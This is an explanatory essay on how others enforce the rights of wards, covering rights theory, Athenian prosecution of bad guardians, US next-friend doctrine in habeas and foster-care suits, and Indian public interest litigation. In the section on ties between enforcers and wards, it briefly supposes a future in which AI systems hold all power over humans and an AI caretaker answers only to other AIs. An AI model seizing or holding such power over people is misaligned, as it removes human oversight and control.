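# Enforcing the rights of parties who cannot enforce their own

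## What it takes to enforce a right for someone else

Some people have legal rights they cannot enforce. Small children are the largest group. Others include people with severe dementia, prisoners whom a state cuts off from the outside world and, in the past, enslaved people. Legal systems let someone else act for them, from relatives who sue in a child's name to inspectors who visit prisons.

A ward, in the broad sense, is any person in another's care or custody who cannot enforce their own rights. The guardian is the person or body that holds power over the ward and is responsible for using it for the ward's good. An enforcer is anyone who acts to make the guardian respect the ward's rights, such as an advocate, an inspector, a lawyer or a judge. Often the guardian is also the enforcer. For example, when a careless driver injures a child, the parents sue. This arrangement fails when the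 guardian harms the ward, because the person with the legal power to complain is then the one who caused the harm.

Lawyers for a boy whom court papers call David T. argued that he was in that position. *Sam and Tony M. v. Carcieri*, a 2010 ruling by the First Circuit, the US federal appeals court that covers Rhode Island, describes his history. The state's Department of Children, Youth and Families took David from his mother in 1996 because of neglect. In 1998 she lost her parental rights and the department became his legal guardian. He lived for two years with a foster mother, Mary Melvin, then in shelters and several psychiatric facilities, then for two years in a residential treatment home, then in three more institutions, the last in Massachusetts. By November 2004 nobody had adopted him, and adoption was no longer the goal of his case plan. In 2007 a suit in the names of David and nine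 other foster children accused the department of failing to keep them safe and find them permanent homes. Three years later the appeals court ruled that the suit could go ahead, but it did not decide whether the accusation was true.

### From harm to compliance

Enforcing a right takes six steps. Somebody notices the harm, makes a claim about it, and gets permission to bring the claim before a body with the power to hear it. That body finds the facts and gives a decision, and then somebody makes the guardian comply. A competent adult with a lawyer can take all these steps in their own name, but a ward can fail at any of them, and one missing step is enough to leave the right without effect.

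Noticing an injury is harder than it looks, even for adults. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, by Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, a standard work in the sociology of law, separates three steps in a dispute: a person perceives an experience as an injury (naming), holds somebody responsible for it (blaming) and asks for a remedy (claiming). Many injuries never get past the first step. A child who has moved between institutions since infancy may have no other childhood to compare with, and a person with dementia may be handled roughly and forget it by evening. They need people who check on them without waiting for a complaint. A court sends a court visitor to see a ward, check their circumstances and report back. A national preventive mechanism is the domestic body that inspects places of detention under OPCAT, the UN's torture-prevention protocol. A national human rights institution,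 created by statute and funded by the state, monitors and promotes human rights across its country.

Somebody then has to make the claim, and the people nearest the ward are often badly placed to do it. Rhode Island's Child Advocate, a state official with statutory power to take legal action for children in the department's custody, told the court that she had looked for such people. She said the relatives, foster parents and court-appointed representatives closest to the children either had a possible conflict of interest or feared retaliation from the department or other state bodies. David did have an older brother, who telephoned every week and had visited at least twice in about three years, but bringing a federal lawsuit requires much more than keeping in touch. A public advocate is an office that speaks or acts for people who lack capacity and have nobody else to do so. In the United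 States, the protection and advocacy system does related work for people with disabilities through a body in each state and territory that has legal power to investigate and sue.

Enforcing a right for someone else also requires permission to sue. Standing is the legal entitlement to bring a particular claim before a court, and courts limit who has it. Lawyers distinguish the ward's own standing, which nobody disputed in David's case, from another person's capacity to sue on the ward's behalf, which the state disputed at length. A next friend or a guardian ad litem can supply that capacity. A next friend sues in the name of a person unable to sue, without being that person's legal guardian. The ward remains the party to the case, and the next friend's position resembles a lawyer's. A guardian ad litem is a person whom a court appoints to look after a ward's interests in one case only. All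 the Rhode Island children had guardians ad litem in the family court, and some had gone through five or six of them, but the First Circuit found nothing in state law that let these representatives act outside the family court's proceedings. They would have had little time to do so anyway, since the court's advocates averaged 400 cases each, according to a 2006 family court report.

Once a claim is before a court, the ward's side has to prove it, but the guardian usually controls the evidence. The department held David's records, chose where he lived and had a say in who saw him. A very young or very ill ward may make a poor witness or none at all. Court visitors, protection and advocacy bodies, and ombudsmen can provide some of the missing evidence. An ombudsman investigates complaints against an institution and recommends remedies but usually cannot order them, so a finding in the ward's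 favour may still leave the decision to the guardian. A judge can order a remedy, but may have to decide what is good for someone who cannot say, on evidence that comes largely from the guardian's side.

A win most easily becomes worthless at the compliance step. The guardian still has custody the day after judgment, and a ward who could not report the original harm cannot report that the guardian is ignoring the order either. Someone has to go back and check, which a helper whose appointment ends with the case cannot do. Enforcement for a ward therefore tends to be a loop, with the last step leading back to the first.

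### Whether a ward who cannot claim has a right at all

Some philosophers have doubted that someone who cannot claim a right can have one. If a right is something its holder can insist on or waive, an infant would seem to have none, and people who act on the infant's behalf would be doing something worthy but not enforcing a right. The dispute matters in practice because each view implies a different job for the enforcer.

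H. L. A. Hart, the British legal philosopher, developed the modern form of the will theory, which holds that the function of a right is to give its holder control over another person's duty. If A owes B a duty, and B may either demand its performance or waive it, B has a right against A. Hart called the right-holder "a small scale sovereign", a phrase the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes in its entry on rights. He once suggested that applying the word "rights" to babies was perhaps idle.

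Neil MacCormick's 1976 essay "Children's Rights: A Test-Case for Theories of Right", which Nino (1992) reprinted in the anthology *Rights*, starts from the claim that every child has a right to care and nurture. No baby can release its parents from the duty to provide them, in fact, in morals or in law, so either children lack the right or the will theory is false. MacCormick rejected the will theory without hesitation and replaced it with a version of the interest theory. On his account, to ascribe to every member of a class a right to some treatment is to suppose that the treatment is normally good for each of them, and so important a good that it would be wrong to withhold it from any. The reason for the treatment must be the right-holder's own good. Saving taxpayers money may be a reason to feed children well, but it doesn't show that children have a right to food.

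Will theorists answer that someone else can choose on the right-holder's behalf. Joel Feinberg's *The Rights of Animals and Future Generations* notes that this is ordinary practice, since infants regularly start legal proceedings through proxies authorized to speak in their names. Hart himself came to accept that a representative might exercise a child's choices until the child could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* lists what this answer must then explain. Somebody must select the representative, on some ground. The representative must choose as the child would if able, which is close to meaningless for a being that has never made a choice. And since the representative now owes the child a duty to choose well, someone else must be able to enforce that duty. The entry raises the possibility that the state could do this, but in David T.'s case the state was itself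 the guardian.

MacCormick had seen a more basic problem with proxies. A parent normally acts for a child, but the duty in question is the parent's own. A right that consisted in the parent's power to demand care from himself, or to excuse himself from giving it, would protect nobody. He did not think that bringing in public officials rescued the will theory either. When officials move a neglected child to another home, they arrange for somebody else to perform the duty without waiving it, and the law may still punish the parent. Officials also lack the free choice that the theory requires, since a child who needs better care must get it whether or not an official wants to act.

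Joseph Raz reached a similar conclusion by considering who may go to court. He held that a person has a right when some aspect of that person's well-being is a sufficient reason for holding somebody else to be under a duty. In "Legal Rights" (1984, also in Nino), he explained why so many lawyers equate having a right with being able to sue. Most legal systems let only the right-holder sue, and Raz thought this was normally sound policy. If anybody could sue over anybody's rights, people would face many malicious or baseless actions, whereas right-holders usually have the motive to protect themselves and good access to the evidence. But he regarded this as a policy about access to courts, and thought we learn little from it about what rights are. The policy also fits wards badly. An infant has neither the motive nor the access to evidence, so two of Raz's reasons for excluding outsiders do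 not apply, but the danger of meddlesome suits remains. Much of the law on who may act for a ward is an attempt to deal with that danger.

The interest theory has its own weak points. It may imply rights that people do not have. For example, a woman may have a strong interest in the lottery paying out on her husband's winning ticket, yet the right to the money is his. Raz also conceded that a journalist's right to protect sources rests on the public's interest in a free press, so the journalist's own interest does not ground the duty. Gopal Sreenivasan has proposed a hybrid in which a right gives its holder as much control over the other person's duty as serves the holder's interests. A competent adult would usually have considerable control, and a newborn perhaps none.

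These objections have little force in the case of wards, whose interests in food, safety and freedom from assault are especially clear. The interest theory also has a decided advantage in explaining enforcement. Under the will theory, infants would have no rights in a legal system that gave nobody the power to act for them, so the system could not violate any. Under the interest theory, they would have rights that the system left unprotected, which seems the better description. MacCormick accordingly held that the right comes first and is the reason for providing a remedy. If the parents die or fail, the child still has the right, and somebody has to find another way of meeting it. The enforcer therefore does not come to own the right, so he may not trade it away for his own convenience, and others can criticise him for serving it badly.

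The interest theory doesn't settle who this somebody is. In Onora O'Neill's account of obligations to children, parents owe care to their own children, and everyone owes it to every child not to mistreat them. These duties are perfect, meaning that it is clear who owes what to whom. The duty to help children whom others mistreat is imperfect. All adults have it, but no adult can discharge it towards every child, and what it demands depends on circumstances and existing institutions. David's right to safety was a right against the department, but no particular neighbour, teacher or former foster mother had a legal duty to take the department to court.

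### Anyone who wishes: orphans in Athens

Classical Athens dealt with that gap by relying largely on private citizens to prosecute. In *The Penalty for Frivolous Prosecutions in Athenian Law*, Harris quotes the orator Lycurgus, who said that the law indicates what people must not do, an accuser denounces the offender, and the judges punish. For many serious offences, the accuser could be *ho boulomenos*, "anyone who wishes".

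The ordinary procedures relied heavily on the victim to act. In *Against Androtion*, Demosthenes praised the lawgiver for offering several routes to the same remedy. A strong and confident man could arrest a thief himself, at the risk of a thousand drachmas. A weaker one could lead the magistrates to the thief, and a poor man could sue before a public arbitrator and risk nothing. But the victim had to be able to choose a route. An orphan could not, so the law let any willing citizen denounce the ill-treatment of orphans to the archon, the magistrate responsible for them. The same procedure protected heiresses, fatherless daughters through whom an estate passed to the next generation.

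Athens also removed the financial risk of bringing such cases. In other public actions, a prosecutor who won less than a fifth of the jurors' votes had to pay a thousand drachmas, more than a craftsman earned in a year. According to *On The Estate Of Pyrrhus* (Isaeus, 1927), a fourth-century speech in modern translation, an informant in a case before the archon paid no deposits or court fees, and no fine even if he won no votes. A convicted guardian faced extreme penalties. In Raz's terms, the city gave up its main filter against bad suits for this one class of victim, and presumably accepted some malicious accusations in order to have more accusers.

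Isaeus mentions the rule in a speech for a client who was disputing an inheritance with a woman who claimed to be the dead man's legitimate daughter. If she really was the heiress, the speaker asked, why had her uncle kept quiet when others treated her as illegitimate? He could have denounced them at no risk. The argument works only if jurors expected an uncle to act once it was safe. He may well have had nothing to denounce, but it is as easy to imagine that he did not care to quarrel. Open standing and free procedure removed two obstacles, but still left it to chance whether anyone would notice the harm and take the trouble to act. The institution lasted all the same, and *Ho boulomenos e le azioni pubbliche ateniesi dalla morte di Alessandro Magno* follows references to volunteer accusers in Athens down to the early years of Augustus.

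### The tie between enforcers and wards

Personal ties to wardship are common among the people who enforce wards' rights. An Athenian who denounced a bad guardian had once been a child, and if he died while his own children were young, they could come under the same archon's care. Every judge and inspector was somebody's ward as a child, and any of them may become one again late in life, after a stroke or with dementia. Many also have a parent in a nursing home or a disabled brother or sister. Mary Melvin agreed to act for David because she still thought of him as part of her family, although she had not seen him since about 1998.

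Such ties help at several of the steps. They help people recognise a harm that the ward cannot describe, give them a reason to spend time and money on someone who can give nothing back, and may help a judge imagine the ward's side of a case. How much enforcement depends on these ties is much less certain. A salaried inspector may do the job well with no feeling for the people in an institution, because inspecting it is their job and a superior reads the reports. But someone had to create the post and keep paying for it, and voters who expect to grow old have a reason to want nursing homes inspected.

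We can find out by looking at cases where the tie is missing. A dominant class is a group that includes the guardians and all the capable enforcers but none of the wards. Slave societies came close to having one, since the judges and jurors who heard an enslaved person's claim to freedom came from a class that owned slaves and did not expect to be enslaved. A future in which AI systems held all the power and humans held none would go further. The guardian would be an AI caretaker, a system that holds power over humans and has the task of using it for their good. Only other AI systems would be able to notice its failures, bring the claim, judge it and make the caretaker comply. None of them would have been a human child or have a human parent in care, so whatever moved them to act would have to come from somewhere else.

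## Next friends: who may sue for a person who cannot

In American federal courts, the usual rule that only the right-holder may sue rests partly on the Constitution, which limits these courts to deciding "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court takes this to mean that a plaintiff must show that the defendant has caused him an injury or soon will, and that a court order would probably remedy it. A newspaper reader who is appalled at how a state treats its foster children has no such injury. The rule keeps many political quarrels out of the courts and leaves each right-holder free to decide whether to sue.

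A ward often cannot decide to sue or act on that decision, so the law has long let a next friend bring the ward's case. England's Habeas Corpus Act of 1679 allowed anyone to complain on a prisoner's behalf, and the jailer then had to justify the detention to a court. In 1869 a federal court in New York heard a wife's petition on behalf of her husband, an army recruit, and in 1948 Congress wrote the practice into the habeas corpus statute. Next friends have also sued for injured children, sought divorces for people with severe mental illness and, in the slave states, claimed freedom for enslaved children. In ordinary civil suits, Rule 17(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a minor without an appointed representative sue through a next friend, but it does not define the term.

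### A prisoner who wanted no help

The leading American case on who qualifies as a next friend concerned a man who did not want anyone to act for him. In December 1987 Ronald Simmons shot two people dead in Russellville, Arkansas, and police then found the bodies of 14 members of his family. Juries sentenced him to death at two trials. He swore that he did not want anyone to appeal for him, and the Arkansas courts found him competent to make that choice.

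Outsiders tried to appeal for Simmons anyway. Louis Franz, a Catholic priest who counselled prisoners, failed in the state's supreme court because he had not shown that he had ever met Simmons. Jonas Whitmore, another prisoner on death row, tried because Arkansas compared death sentences with one another, and he hoped his own crime would look less grave if the comparison included Simmons's.

In *Whitmore v. Arkansas* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court found this interest too speculative to let Whitmore sue for himself, then considered whether he could sue as a next friend. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for seven of the nine justices, drew two requirements from earlier cases. A next friend must explain why the real party cannot appear, for instance because he is mentally incompetent or out of reach, and must be "truly dedicated" to that person's best interests. Rehnquist noted that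 lower courts had suggested a next friend must also have "some significant relationship" with the person, and he placed the burden of proof on whoever wants to act as next friend.

Whitmore lost because Simmons was competent and could reach a court. The justices therefore did not need to decide whether a next friend must have a significant relationship with the person, and they left that suggestion unresolved. Much of the later disagreement comes from it. *Unnamed & Uncharged* (Harman-Heath 2020), a law journal article on secret detention, treats the relationship as a third requirement of *Whitmore*. The opinion's wording is weaker, and several appeals courts have declined to read it so strictly.

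Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, joined by Justice William Brennan. He thought the Constitution required an appeal in every capital case, whatever the defendant wanted, because the public has its own interest in preventing wrongful executions. Since 1983 the Arkansas Supreme Court had reversed in 8 of the 19 death penalty cases it heard on direct appeal. Marshall also pointed out that judges had made the rules on next friends and could relax them. Simmons met every constitutional condition for bringing a case, so a next friend would meet them too. A rule against strangers would also prevent courts from deciding any claim that only a stranger would raise.

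Marshall's argument is about the public's interest more than the prisoner's. Simmons could have enforced his right to appeal and chose not to, so he was not a ward in this respect, and a next friend would have overruled him. In a footnote that bears more directly on wards, Marshall could not believe that the Court would let a state execute an incompetent prisoner without an appeal merely because nobody close enough to the prisoner had come forward. He thought a court would have to appoint someone.

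### Prisoners in military custody

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States held prisoners who plainly could not go to court themselves, and judges had to decide how much a next friend's relationship with the prisoner mattered. Yaser Hamdi, whom American or allied forces had captured in Afghanistan, was in a Navy jail in Norfolk, Virginia. In May 2002, Frank Dunham, the local federal public defender, and Christian Peregrim, a private citizen from New Jersey, each petitioned for his release. Neither had communicated with Hamdi. A trial judge accepted Dunham as next friend and ordered the Navy to let him meet Hamdi in private.

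The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and four neighbouring states, reversed that order in *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2002). It held that a next friend with no prior relationship with the prisoner could not proceed. The judges did not doubt Dunham's sincerity, but they saw no principled way to distinguish him from someone seeking attention, since anyone can claim to be dedicated. Someone close to the prisoner is also more likely to feel the prisoner's injury as his own. Dunham had conceded that Hamdi might well call him an infidel and send him away.

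Hamdi's father was available, and Dunham had been in touch with him. The father filed his own petition, and the same court accepted him as next friend. Dunham became a lawyer in the father's case and argued it before the Supreme Court, which ruled in 2004 that a citizen in Hamdi's position must have a fair chance to contest the grounds for holding him. The strict rule did Hamdi little harm because his father was free to sue. The Fourth Circuit noted that a prisoner with no significant relationships "might be a different case".

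A lawyer's professional tie to a client could be enough to let her sue as his next friend. Federal agents arrested Jose Padilla at a Chicago airport in May 2002, and a week later a judge appointed Donna Newman as his lawyer. She met him and his family several times before the president ordered the military to hold him as an enemy combatant. When she petitioned on his behalf, the government objected that their relationship was not "longstanding". The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, accepted her because she had a professional duty to Padilla and may have been the only person who knew what he had wanted before the military took him. The Supreme Court later threw out the petition because she had filed it in the wrong district.

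At the other extreme, a coalition of clergy, lawyers and law professors petitioned for the prisoners at the US naval base at Guantanamo Bay, Cuba, without knowing any of them or trying to contact them. In *Coalition of Clergy, Lawyers, and Professors v. Bush* (2002), the Ninth Circuit refused to let the coalition sue, and repeated a warning from an earlier opinion that a well-meaning next friend may make the prisoner a pawn in a larger game. The coalition's own suit illustrated the risk, because the trial judge had dismissed the petition and then ruled that no American court could hear the prisoners' claims at all. The appeals court struck out that second ruling, but for nine months it had stood against prisoners who may never have heard of the coalition.

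The Ninth Circuit held that whether a relationship is significant depends on the prisoner's other relationships, so a slight connection might be enough for a man who has no better one. Judge Marsha Berzon, who agreed with the result, would have gone further and required no relationship where none was practically possible. Under her approach, a stranger would have to make a convincing case for his dedication, including a reasonable effort to reach the prisoner. He would also have to show that nobody closer to the prisoner could appear, and that no other prisoner was already litigating the same question.

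Relatives had an easier time qualifying as next friends. When families of Guantanamo prisoners brought *Rasul v. Bush*, the government did not contest that status but argued that American courts had no power over claims by foreigners in military custody. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2004. But a rule that depends on relationships gives most help to wards whose relatives are able to sue. The early suits came from British, Australian and Kuwaiti prisoners and their families. The coalition had argued that Afghans and Pakistanis were less likely to have relatives with the money and knowledge to sue in the United States, and Berzon thought the point might have merit with better evidence.

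Sami al Hajj, a Sudanese cameraman for Al Jazeera held at Guantanamo, acted as next friend for 50 of his fellow prisoners. Unlike the American volunteers, he was imprisoned with them. Judges later required proof that each prisoner wanted to sue, and dismissed petitions when lawyers could not produce a signed authorization. This requirement protects prisoners from lawsuits they never asked for, but it works less well for a prisoner who distrusts any American who asks him to sign a form.

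In 2017 the government went further and kept a prisoner's name secret. It was holding an American citizen in Iraq as an enemy combatant after his capture in Syria. He had asked for a lawyer and not received one. When the American Civil Liberties Union Foundation petitioned for him, in *ACLU Foundation v. Mattis*, the government replied that the foundation had no significant relationship with him. As Harman-Heath remarks, this was true only because the government would not reveal who he was. After about three months Judge Tanya Chutkan accepted the foundation as next friend, drawing support from Berzon's opinion. She ordered the military to let the foundation's lawyers speak to him, and he agreed to have them represent him. He went free in October 2018.

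The problem arose again in 2025, when the government flew migrants to Guantanamo and sent Venezuelan men to a prison in El Salvador. Relatives sued as next friends in both cases, and some lawyers also did so for the men in El Salvador. Some families learned where a son or brother was only when they recognised him in pictures that officials had published.

### Foster children and the divided courts

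Like a secret prisoner, a foster child wants to sue the body that decides whom the child may see. In David T.'s case, the First Circuit accepted a sociology professor as next friend even though he had never met the children, because foster children often have no significant relationships. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., has likewise held that the requirement of a significant relationship can be set aside for a child who has none.

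The fullest recent discussion is in *Doe v. Hochul*, which the Second Circuit decided in June 2025. A social worker who used the name Mary Doe wanted to sue as next friend of all viable fetuses in New York to challenge a 2019 state law that removed criminal penalties for abortion. A trial judge refused because she had no significant relationship with them. The appeals court held that this was a mistake. It found no such requirement in Rule 17(c) and noted that *Whitmore* had stopped short of adopting one. A relationship is good evidence of dedication, and judges should be sceptical when it is missing, but a fixed rule could shut out some people altogether.

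The court relied on a 1989 case of its own in which a committee of teachers sued over hiring at a school whose pupils were in New York City's custody or guardianship. The teachers were not related to the children, but some worked closely with them, and the city was unlikely to sue over its own school policies.

Doe still lost because she had not described a single fetus in the proposed class, the threat to it or how the new law had caused that threat. The judges explained that a next friend relies on the injury of a real party, so there must be an identifiable party with an injury. The court did not decide whether a fetus can have a next friend. A later version of the complaint did describe one fetus, with the mother and grandmother as next friends, but it also failed because the danger came from the mother's violent former partner and not from the law. These rulings suggest that a court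 need not ask how well the next friend knows the ward to stop many suits by people pursuing a general cause.

A judge in North Carolina took the opposite approach. In August 2024 eight adults sued state officials and seven counties on behalf of 13 foster children, and asked to represent a class of about 11,000. They alleged that the authorities moved children between placements too often and kept too many in institutions. Judge Frank Whitney dismissed the case, *Bolch v. Cooper*, in September 2025 because none of the adults had a significant relationship with the child they spoke for. Carolina Journal's *NC foster care system ‘in crisis,’ according to appellate filing* sets out his reasons. Whitney found it unclear whether four of the adults had ever met or communicated with the children. Three others had closer ties: Steven Bolch had fostered one child, Anne Richey had fostered another,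 and Jackson Albert had lived with a third in his parents' home. But these children had since moved elsewhere, and the complaint did not explain what contact the adults still had with them.

Whitney wrote that he had great sympathy for the children and was troubled by what they alleged, but he thought *Hamdi* left him no choice. He took the adults' knowledge of the foster system and their wish to improve it as further signs that they were not the right people to bring the suit. In April 2026 another judge, Matthew Orso, refused to reconsider. The children's lawyers argued that this was the "different case" mentioned in *Hamdi*. Orso replied that a passing remark about a future case did not bind him. He added that, without jurisdiction, he could not appoint a guardian ad litem for the children.

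The children appealed to the Fourth Circuit, which had apparently not ruled by early December 2026. Their supporters are encouraged by another of its decisions. In June 2026, the court revived a seven-year-old suit over West Virginia's foster care and held that federal courts have a duty to remedy the system's failings (Young, 2026, *Lawsuit Against W.Va.’s. Foster Care System To Proceed*). But a duty to hear such cases doesn't settle who may bring them.

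### Which mistake is worse

The state and counties defend the strict rule in their *Response Brief of Appellees* (2026), arguing that a foster child is even more exposed to a bad next friend than an adult prisoner is. Hamdi could at least have sent Dunham away, but a small child cannot object to a suit, choose its aims or dismiss the person who brought it. They say a New York advocacy group, A Better Childhood, recruited eight people to serve its plan for reform and passed over adults who knew the children. Three of the children, siblings called Sara, Leah and Harry in the court papers, had grandparents who wanted to adopt them and an aunt and uncle who had cared for them for months, but the next friend who sued for them was a stranger.

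There are good reasons to require a next friend to know the child. A campaign group wants to change the system, while a particular child may want something smaller, such as to stay with a foster mother she likes. Somebody who knows her is more likely to notice when the two conflict. Judges can also check whether two people have met more easily than they can measure devotion. Whitney's dismissal left the children free to sue again with better next friends.

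The National Association of Counsel for Children (2026) and three other groups argue against the strict rule in a brief supporting the appeal. They draw on the complaint to explain why the same three siblings' grandparents were so distant. Social services allegedly limited the grandparents to one 15-minute telephone call a month because officials "didn't want the children to become more attached". Sylvia, the 13-year-old whom Richey had fostered, formed a strong bond with her, and Richey visited her daily in hospital after Sylvia harmed herself. The agency then allegedly cut back their calls, ended all contact and refused to return Sylvia, even after Richey obtained the licence for more intensive care. Another child, Alice, had moved 18 times and was in a psychiatric facility in South Carolina that did not let her communicate with anyone outside.

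No court has tested these allegations. If they are true, the agency broke the relationships and then had the case dismissed because they were broken. Frequent moves between homes, which are among the failures the children are suing over, would have the same effect even if the agency did not intend it. The strict rule therefore gives a custodian more protection from a ward's lawsuit the more it isolates the ward.

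The government's answer that the grandparents could have sued is weaker than it looks, because they hoped to adopt the children and would have risked antagonizing the agency that controlled their contact with them. Nobody has shown that the grandparents were afraid, but the fear of retaliation that Rhode Island's Child Advocate described would be understandable. Relatives may also have their own interests. Courts have sometimes refused to let even a mother act as next friend when she did not show that she was acting for her child's benefit. A relationship is useful evidence of loyalty but does not prove it, and other evidence is available.

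The stakes for the children may also be large. In Tennessee, the share of foster children living in institutions and group homes fell from 22% to 9% between 2001 and 2009, after next friends had brought a class action. The National Association of Counsel for Children credits the lawsuit. These figures show that a system can change a great deal under court oversight, but not how much of the fall the lawsuit caused, since other policies were changing too.

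Both errors are real risks, but a court has more ways to correct the first. It can supervise a next friend, question him about the ward and replace him if he serves some other cause. If the court turns him away at the outset, the ward may never get another chance to sue. The argument for strict limits on next friends is therefore strongest where somebody close to the ward is willing and free to sue, as Hamdi's father was, or where the ward can say what he wants. It is weakest for a young child whose custodian controls all her relationships. This favours the Second Circuit's approach, but not letting anyone at all sue, as India's courts have come close to doing.

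Judges can also look for a better next friend before they dismiss a case. Harman-Heath accepts that a court cannot decide a case without a proper next friend, and he quotes the Supreme Court's view that the absence of any other plaintiff is no reason to find standing. But a court always has power to find out whether it has jurisdiction. He proposes using this power to make the government identify someone close to a secret prisoner and tell that person about the case. A judge could ask a foster care agency for the names of adults who know the child, and invite them to take over from the stranger who sued. If they were unwilling or afraid, the judge could do as Marshall expected and appoint someone. Orso believed he had no power to do this, and the Fourth Circuit now has to decide whether he was right.

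## Letters to judges and public interest litigation in India

Since the late 1970s, the Supreme Court of India has let almost anyone acting in good faith bring a claim for people too poor or too confined to bring their own, without showing any relationship to them, and it has sometimes opened a case in response to a letter. Indian lawyers call this public interest litigation. It rests on Article 32 of the constitution, which lets people go straight to the Supreme Court when the state violates their fundamental rights, such as life, liberty and freedom from forced labour.

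Prime Minister Indira Gandhi ruled under a state of emergency from 1975 to 1977, and in 1976 the court held that people she had detained could not ask a judge to release them. *Public Interest Litigation in India* (Gauri 2009) sets out a widely held view that the judges lost public support over this and later took an interest in the poor to win it back. By the end of 1983 they had changed who may sue, what form a claim must take and who gathers the evidence.

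### Prisoners and strangers

In 1979 Sunil Batra, a prisoner under sentence of death in Delhi, wrote to a judge of the Supreme Court of India about another prisoner, Prem Chand. He said that a head warder had tortured Prem Chand to extort money from his visiting relatives. The court treated the letter as a habeas corpus petition in *Sunil Batra (ii) v. Delhi Administration* (1979). "Forms were forsaken since freedom was at stake," wrote Justice V. R. Krishna Iyer. The court appointed a lawyer, Y. S. Chitale, as amicus curiae, who assists the judges without representing either side. It let him visit the prison, meet Prem Chand, read the documents and interview witnesses, little of which Batra could have done from his cell. The court found that the assault had taken place, and ordered complaint boxes and regular outside visits so that prisoners would not have to rely on getting a letter to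 a judge.

The same year, a lawyer, Kapila Hingorani, read newspaper articles about people awaiting trial in the jails of Bihar and petitioned on their behalf, though she had no tie to any of them. Some had been in jail for longer than any sentence they could have received. The case was named after one prisoner, Hussainara Khatoon, and the Supreme Court Observer's *On an Average, the Court Receives over 25,000 PILs a Year* counts it as the first public interest litigation. The judges ordered the release of many of the prisoners and held that the constitution guarantees a speedy trial.

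The general rule on standing dates from December 1981. The Asian Development Bank's *SP Gupta vs. Union of India, AIR 1982 SC 149* describes the case, in which lawyers challenged a letter from the law minister asking short-term judges to consent to permanent posts in other states. Justice P. N. Bhagwati began with the traditional rule that only a person who has suffered a legal injury may sue. He then held that when poverty, helplessness, disability or social disadvantage keeps a person or a definite class of people from going to court, any member of the public may do so on their behalf. Anyone who does this must act in good faith, not for private profit or political advantage.

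### A letter about stone quarries

In February 1982 the campaign group Bandhua Mukti Morcha (Bonded Labour Liberation Front) wrote to Bhagwati about stone quarries in Faridabad, near Delhi. It had found workers there and believed their employers were using debt to hold them, which a 1976 law forbids.

Such a letter would now go first to a special cell in the court's registry. Guidelines from 1988 list the subjects its staff may pass on, including bonded labour, neglected children and ill-treatment in jail. The registry may ask "the authority concerned" for a report before a nominated judge sees the letter, according to the court's handbook, as quoted in Deccan Herald. The judge then decides whether to register the letter as a petition. When a prisoner complains of a beating, the judge may therefore read the jail's account before anyone independent has spoken to the prisoner.

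The court treated the letter as a petition almost at once and appointed two lawyers as commissioners to visit the quarries and interview the workers. Within days they reported air so dusty that it was hard to breathe, a shortage of clean water, and workers who said they could not leave. The court then sent S. B. Patwardhan, an academic from the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, to make a fuller study, and told the state of Haryana to pay towards the cost.

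Haryana objected that an unsworn letter could not start a case, that the court had no power to send out commissioners, and that nobody had cross-examined the people they interviewed. It also said the workers might be doing forced labour without being legally bonded labourers. Bhagwati replied in December 1983 that Article 32 prescribes no particular procedure, and that adversarial procedure, which assumes two equal sides, is unfair when one of them can neither find witnesses nor pay a lawyer. The commissioners' findings would count as provisional evidence. Haryana would get copies and could answer them with sworn statements, and the judges would decide how much weight to give each side. He also held that where workers do forced labour, a court should presume they are bonded until the employer or the state proves otherwise.

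Using commissioners is a good way around the guardian's usual control of the evidence. The commissioners were independent of the quarry owners, and the workers did not have to risk their jobs by coming to court. But the method's fairness depends on the chance to dispute a report, especially when the findings may harm somebody other than the state.

The judgment contained 21 directions on identifying and freeing bonded workers, paying the minimum wage, providing water and controlling dust. The court also sent a labour ministry official to the quarries to check on progress. Indian judges often keep such cases open for years, issuing interim orders and calling for reports. This way, somebody has the job of checking whether the orders are followed, which an ordinary judgment does not provide for. These checks don't guarantee that conditions will improve, and the court was still dealing with the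 Faridabad quarries in 1991.

### How many letters become cases

Hardly any letters get as far as the one about the quarries. Figures that the registry released under India's Right to Information Act, and that Deccan Herald reported, cover the years 2008 to 2012:

| Year | Letters received | Letters turned into cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 20,821 | 3 |
| 2009 | 20,904 | 1 |
| 2010 | 24,611 | 1 |
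| 2011 | 35,026 | 0 |
| 2012 | 41,314 | 0 |

That is about one letter in 28,500. The number of letters has since grown, reaching 70,403 in 2019. The Supreme Court Observer's *Political interests, personal agendas, bland orders* gives 113,904 for 2021 and 103,934 for the first ten months of 2022, but these totals include the few hundred formal petitions that arrive each year. The court registered 570 public interest cases in 2025, the most in recent years, according to official figures reported by LatestLaws (2026). Even if all of them had begun as letters, which is very unlikely, that would be about one case for every 200 letters at the 2021 rate.

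Many of the rejected letters presumably concern private quarrels or matters for another court, so the success rate alone doesn't show that the court is ignoring wards, but nobody outside the court can tell whether it is. Aparna Chandra, a law professor who has studied the court's records, told the Supreme Court Observer that the registry disposes of most letters itself. An American judge who turns away a next friend has to give reasons, and a higher court can reverse the decision. According to case papers on the legal database Indian Kanoon, a man awaiting trial in Kalyan, near Mumbai, sent a petition to the Chief Justice through his jail in March 2023. After seven weeks without a reply, he filed a freedom of information request to ask why. By then he had been in custody for about three and a half years.

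The court has thus allowed people to bring claims on behalf of others, and has moved the difficult decision of which claims to hear from a judge to an office. A clerk with tens of thousands of letters may well choose less carefully than a judge with one petition.

### Who wins

Gauri examined whether the court's sympathies had changed. He collected 310 Supreme Court cases, including many on the fundamental rights of women, children and disadvantaged castes and tribes, which made up most of the sample, and some that the court had expressly called public interest litigation. His team recorded the social class of the people whose interests each case served, even when a lawyer or activist had filed it. They counted professionals, landowners, business people and most salaried employees as advantaged, but not peasants, labourers, prisoners or most members of disadvantaged castes and tribes.

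Before 1990, disadvantaged claimants won 71% of their cases and advantaged claimants 58%. In the 1990s advantaged claimants won more often, and from 2000 to 2008 they won 73% of their cases while disadvantaged claimants won 47%. Both later gaps are statistically significant, though Gauri could classify the claimants in only 66 cases from the last period. The gap before 1990 is not significant, so the evidence that judges once favoured the poor is much weaker than the evidence that the poor later did worse.

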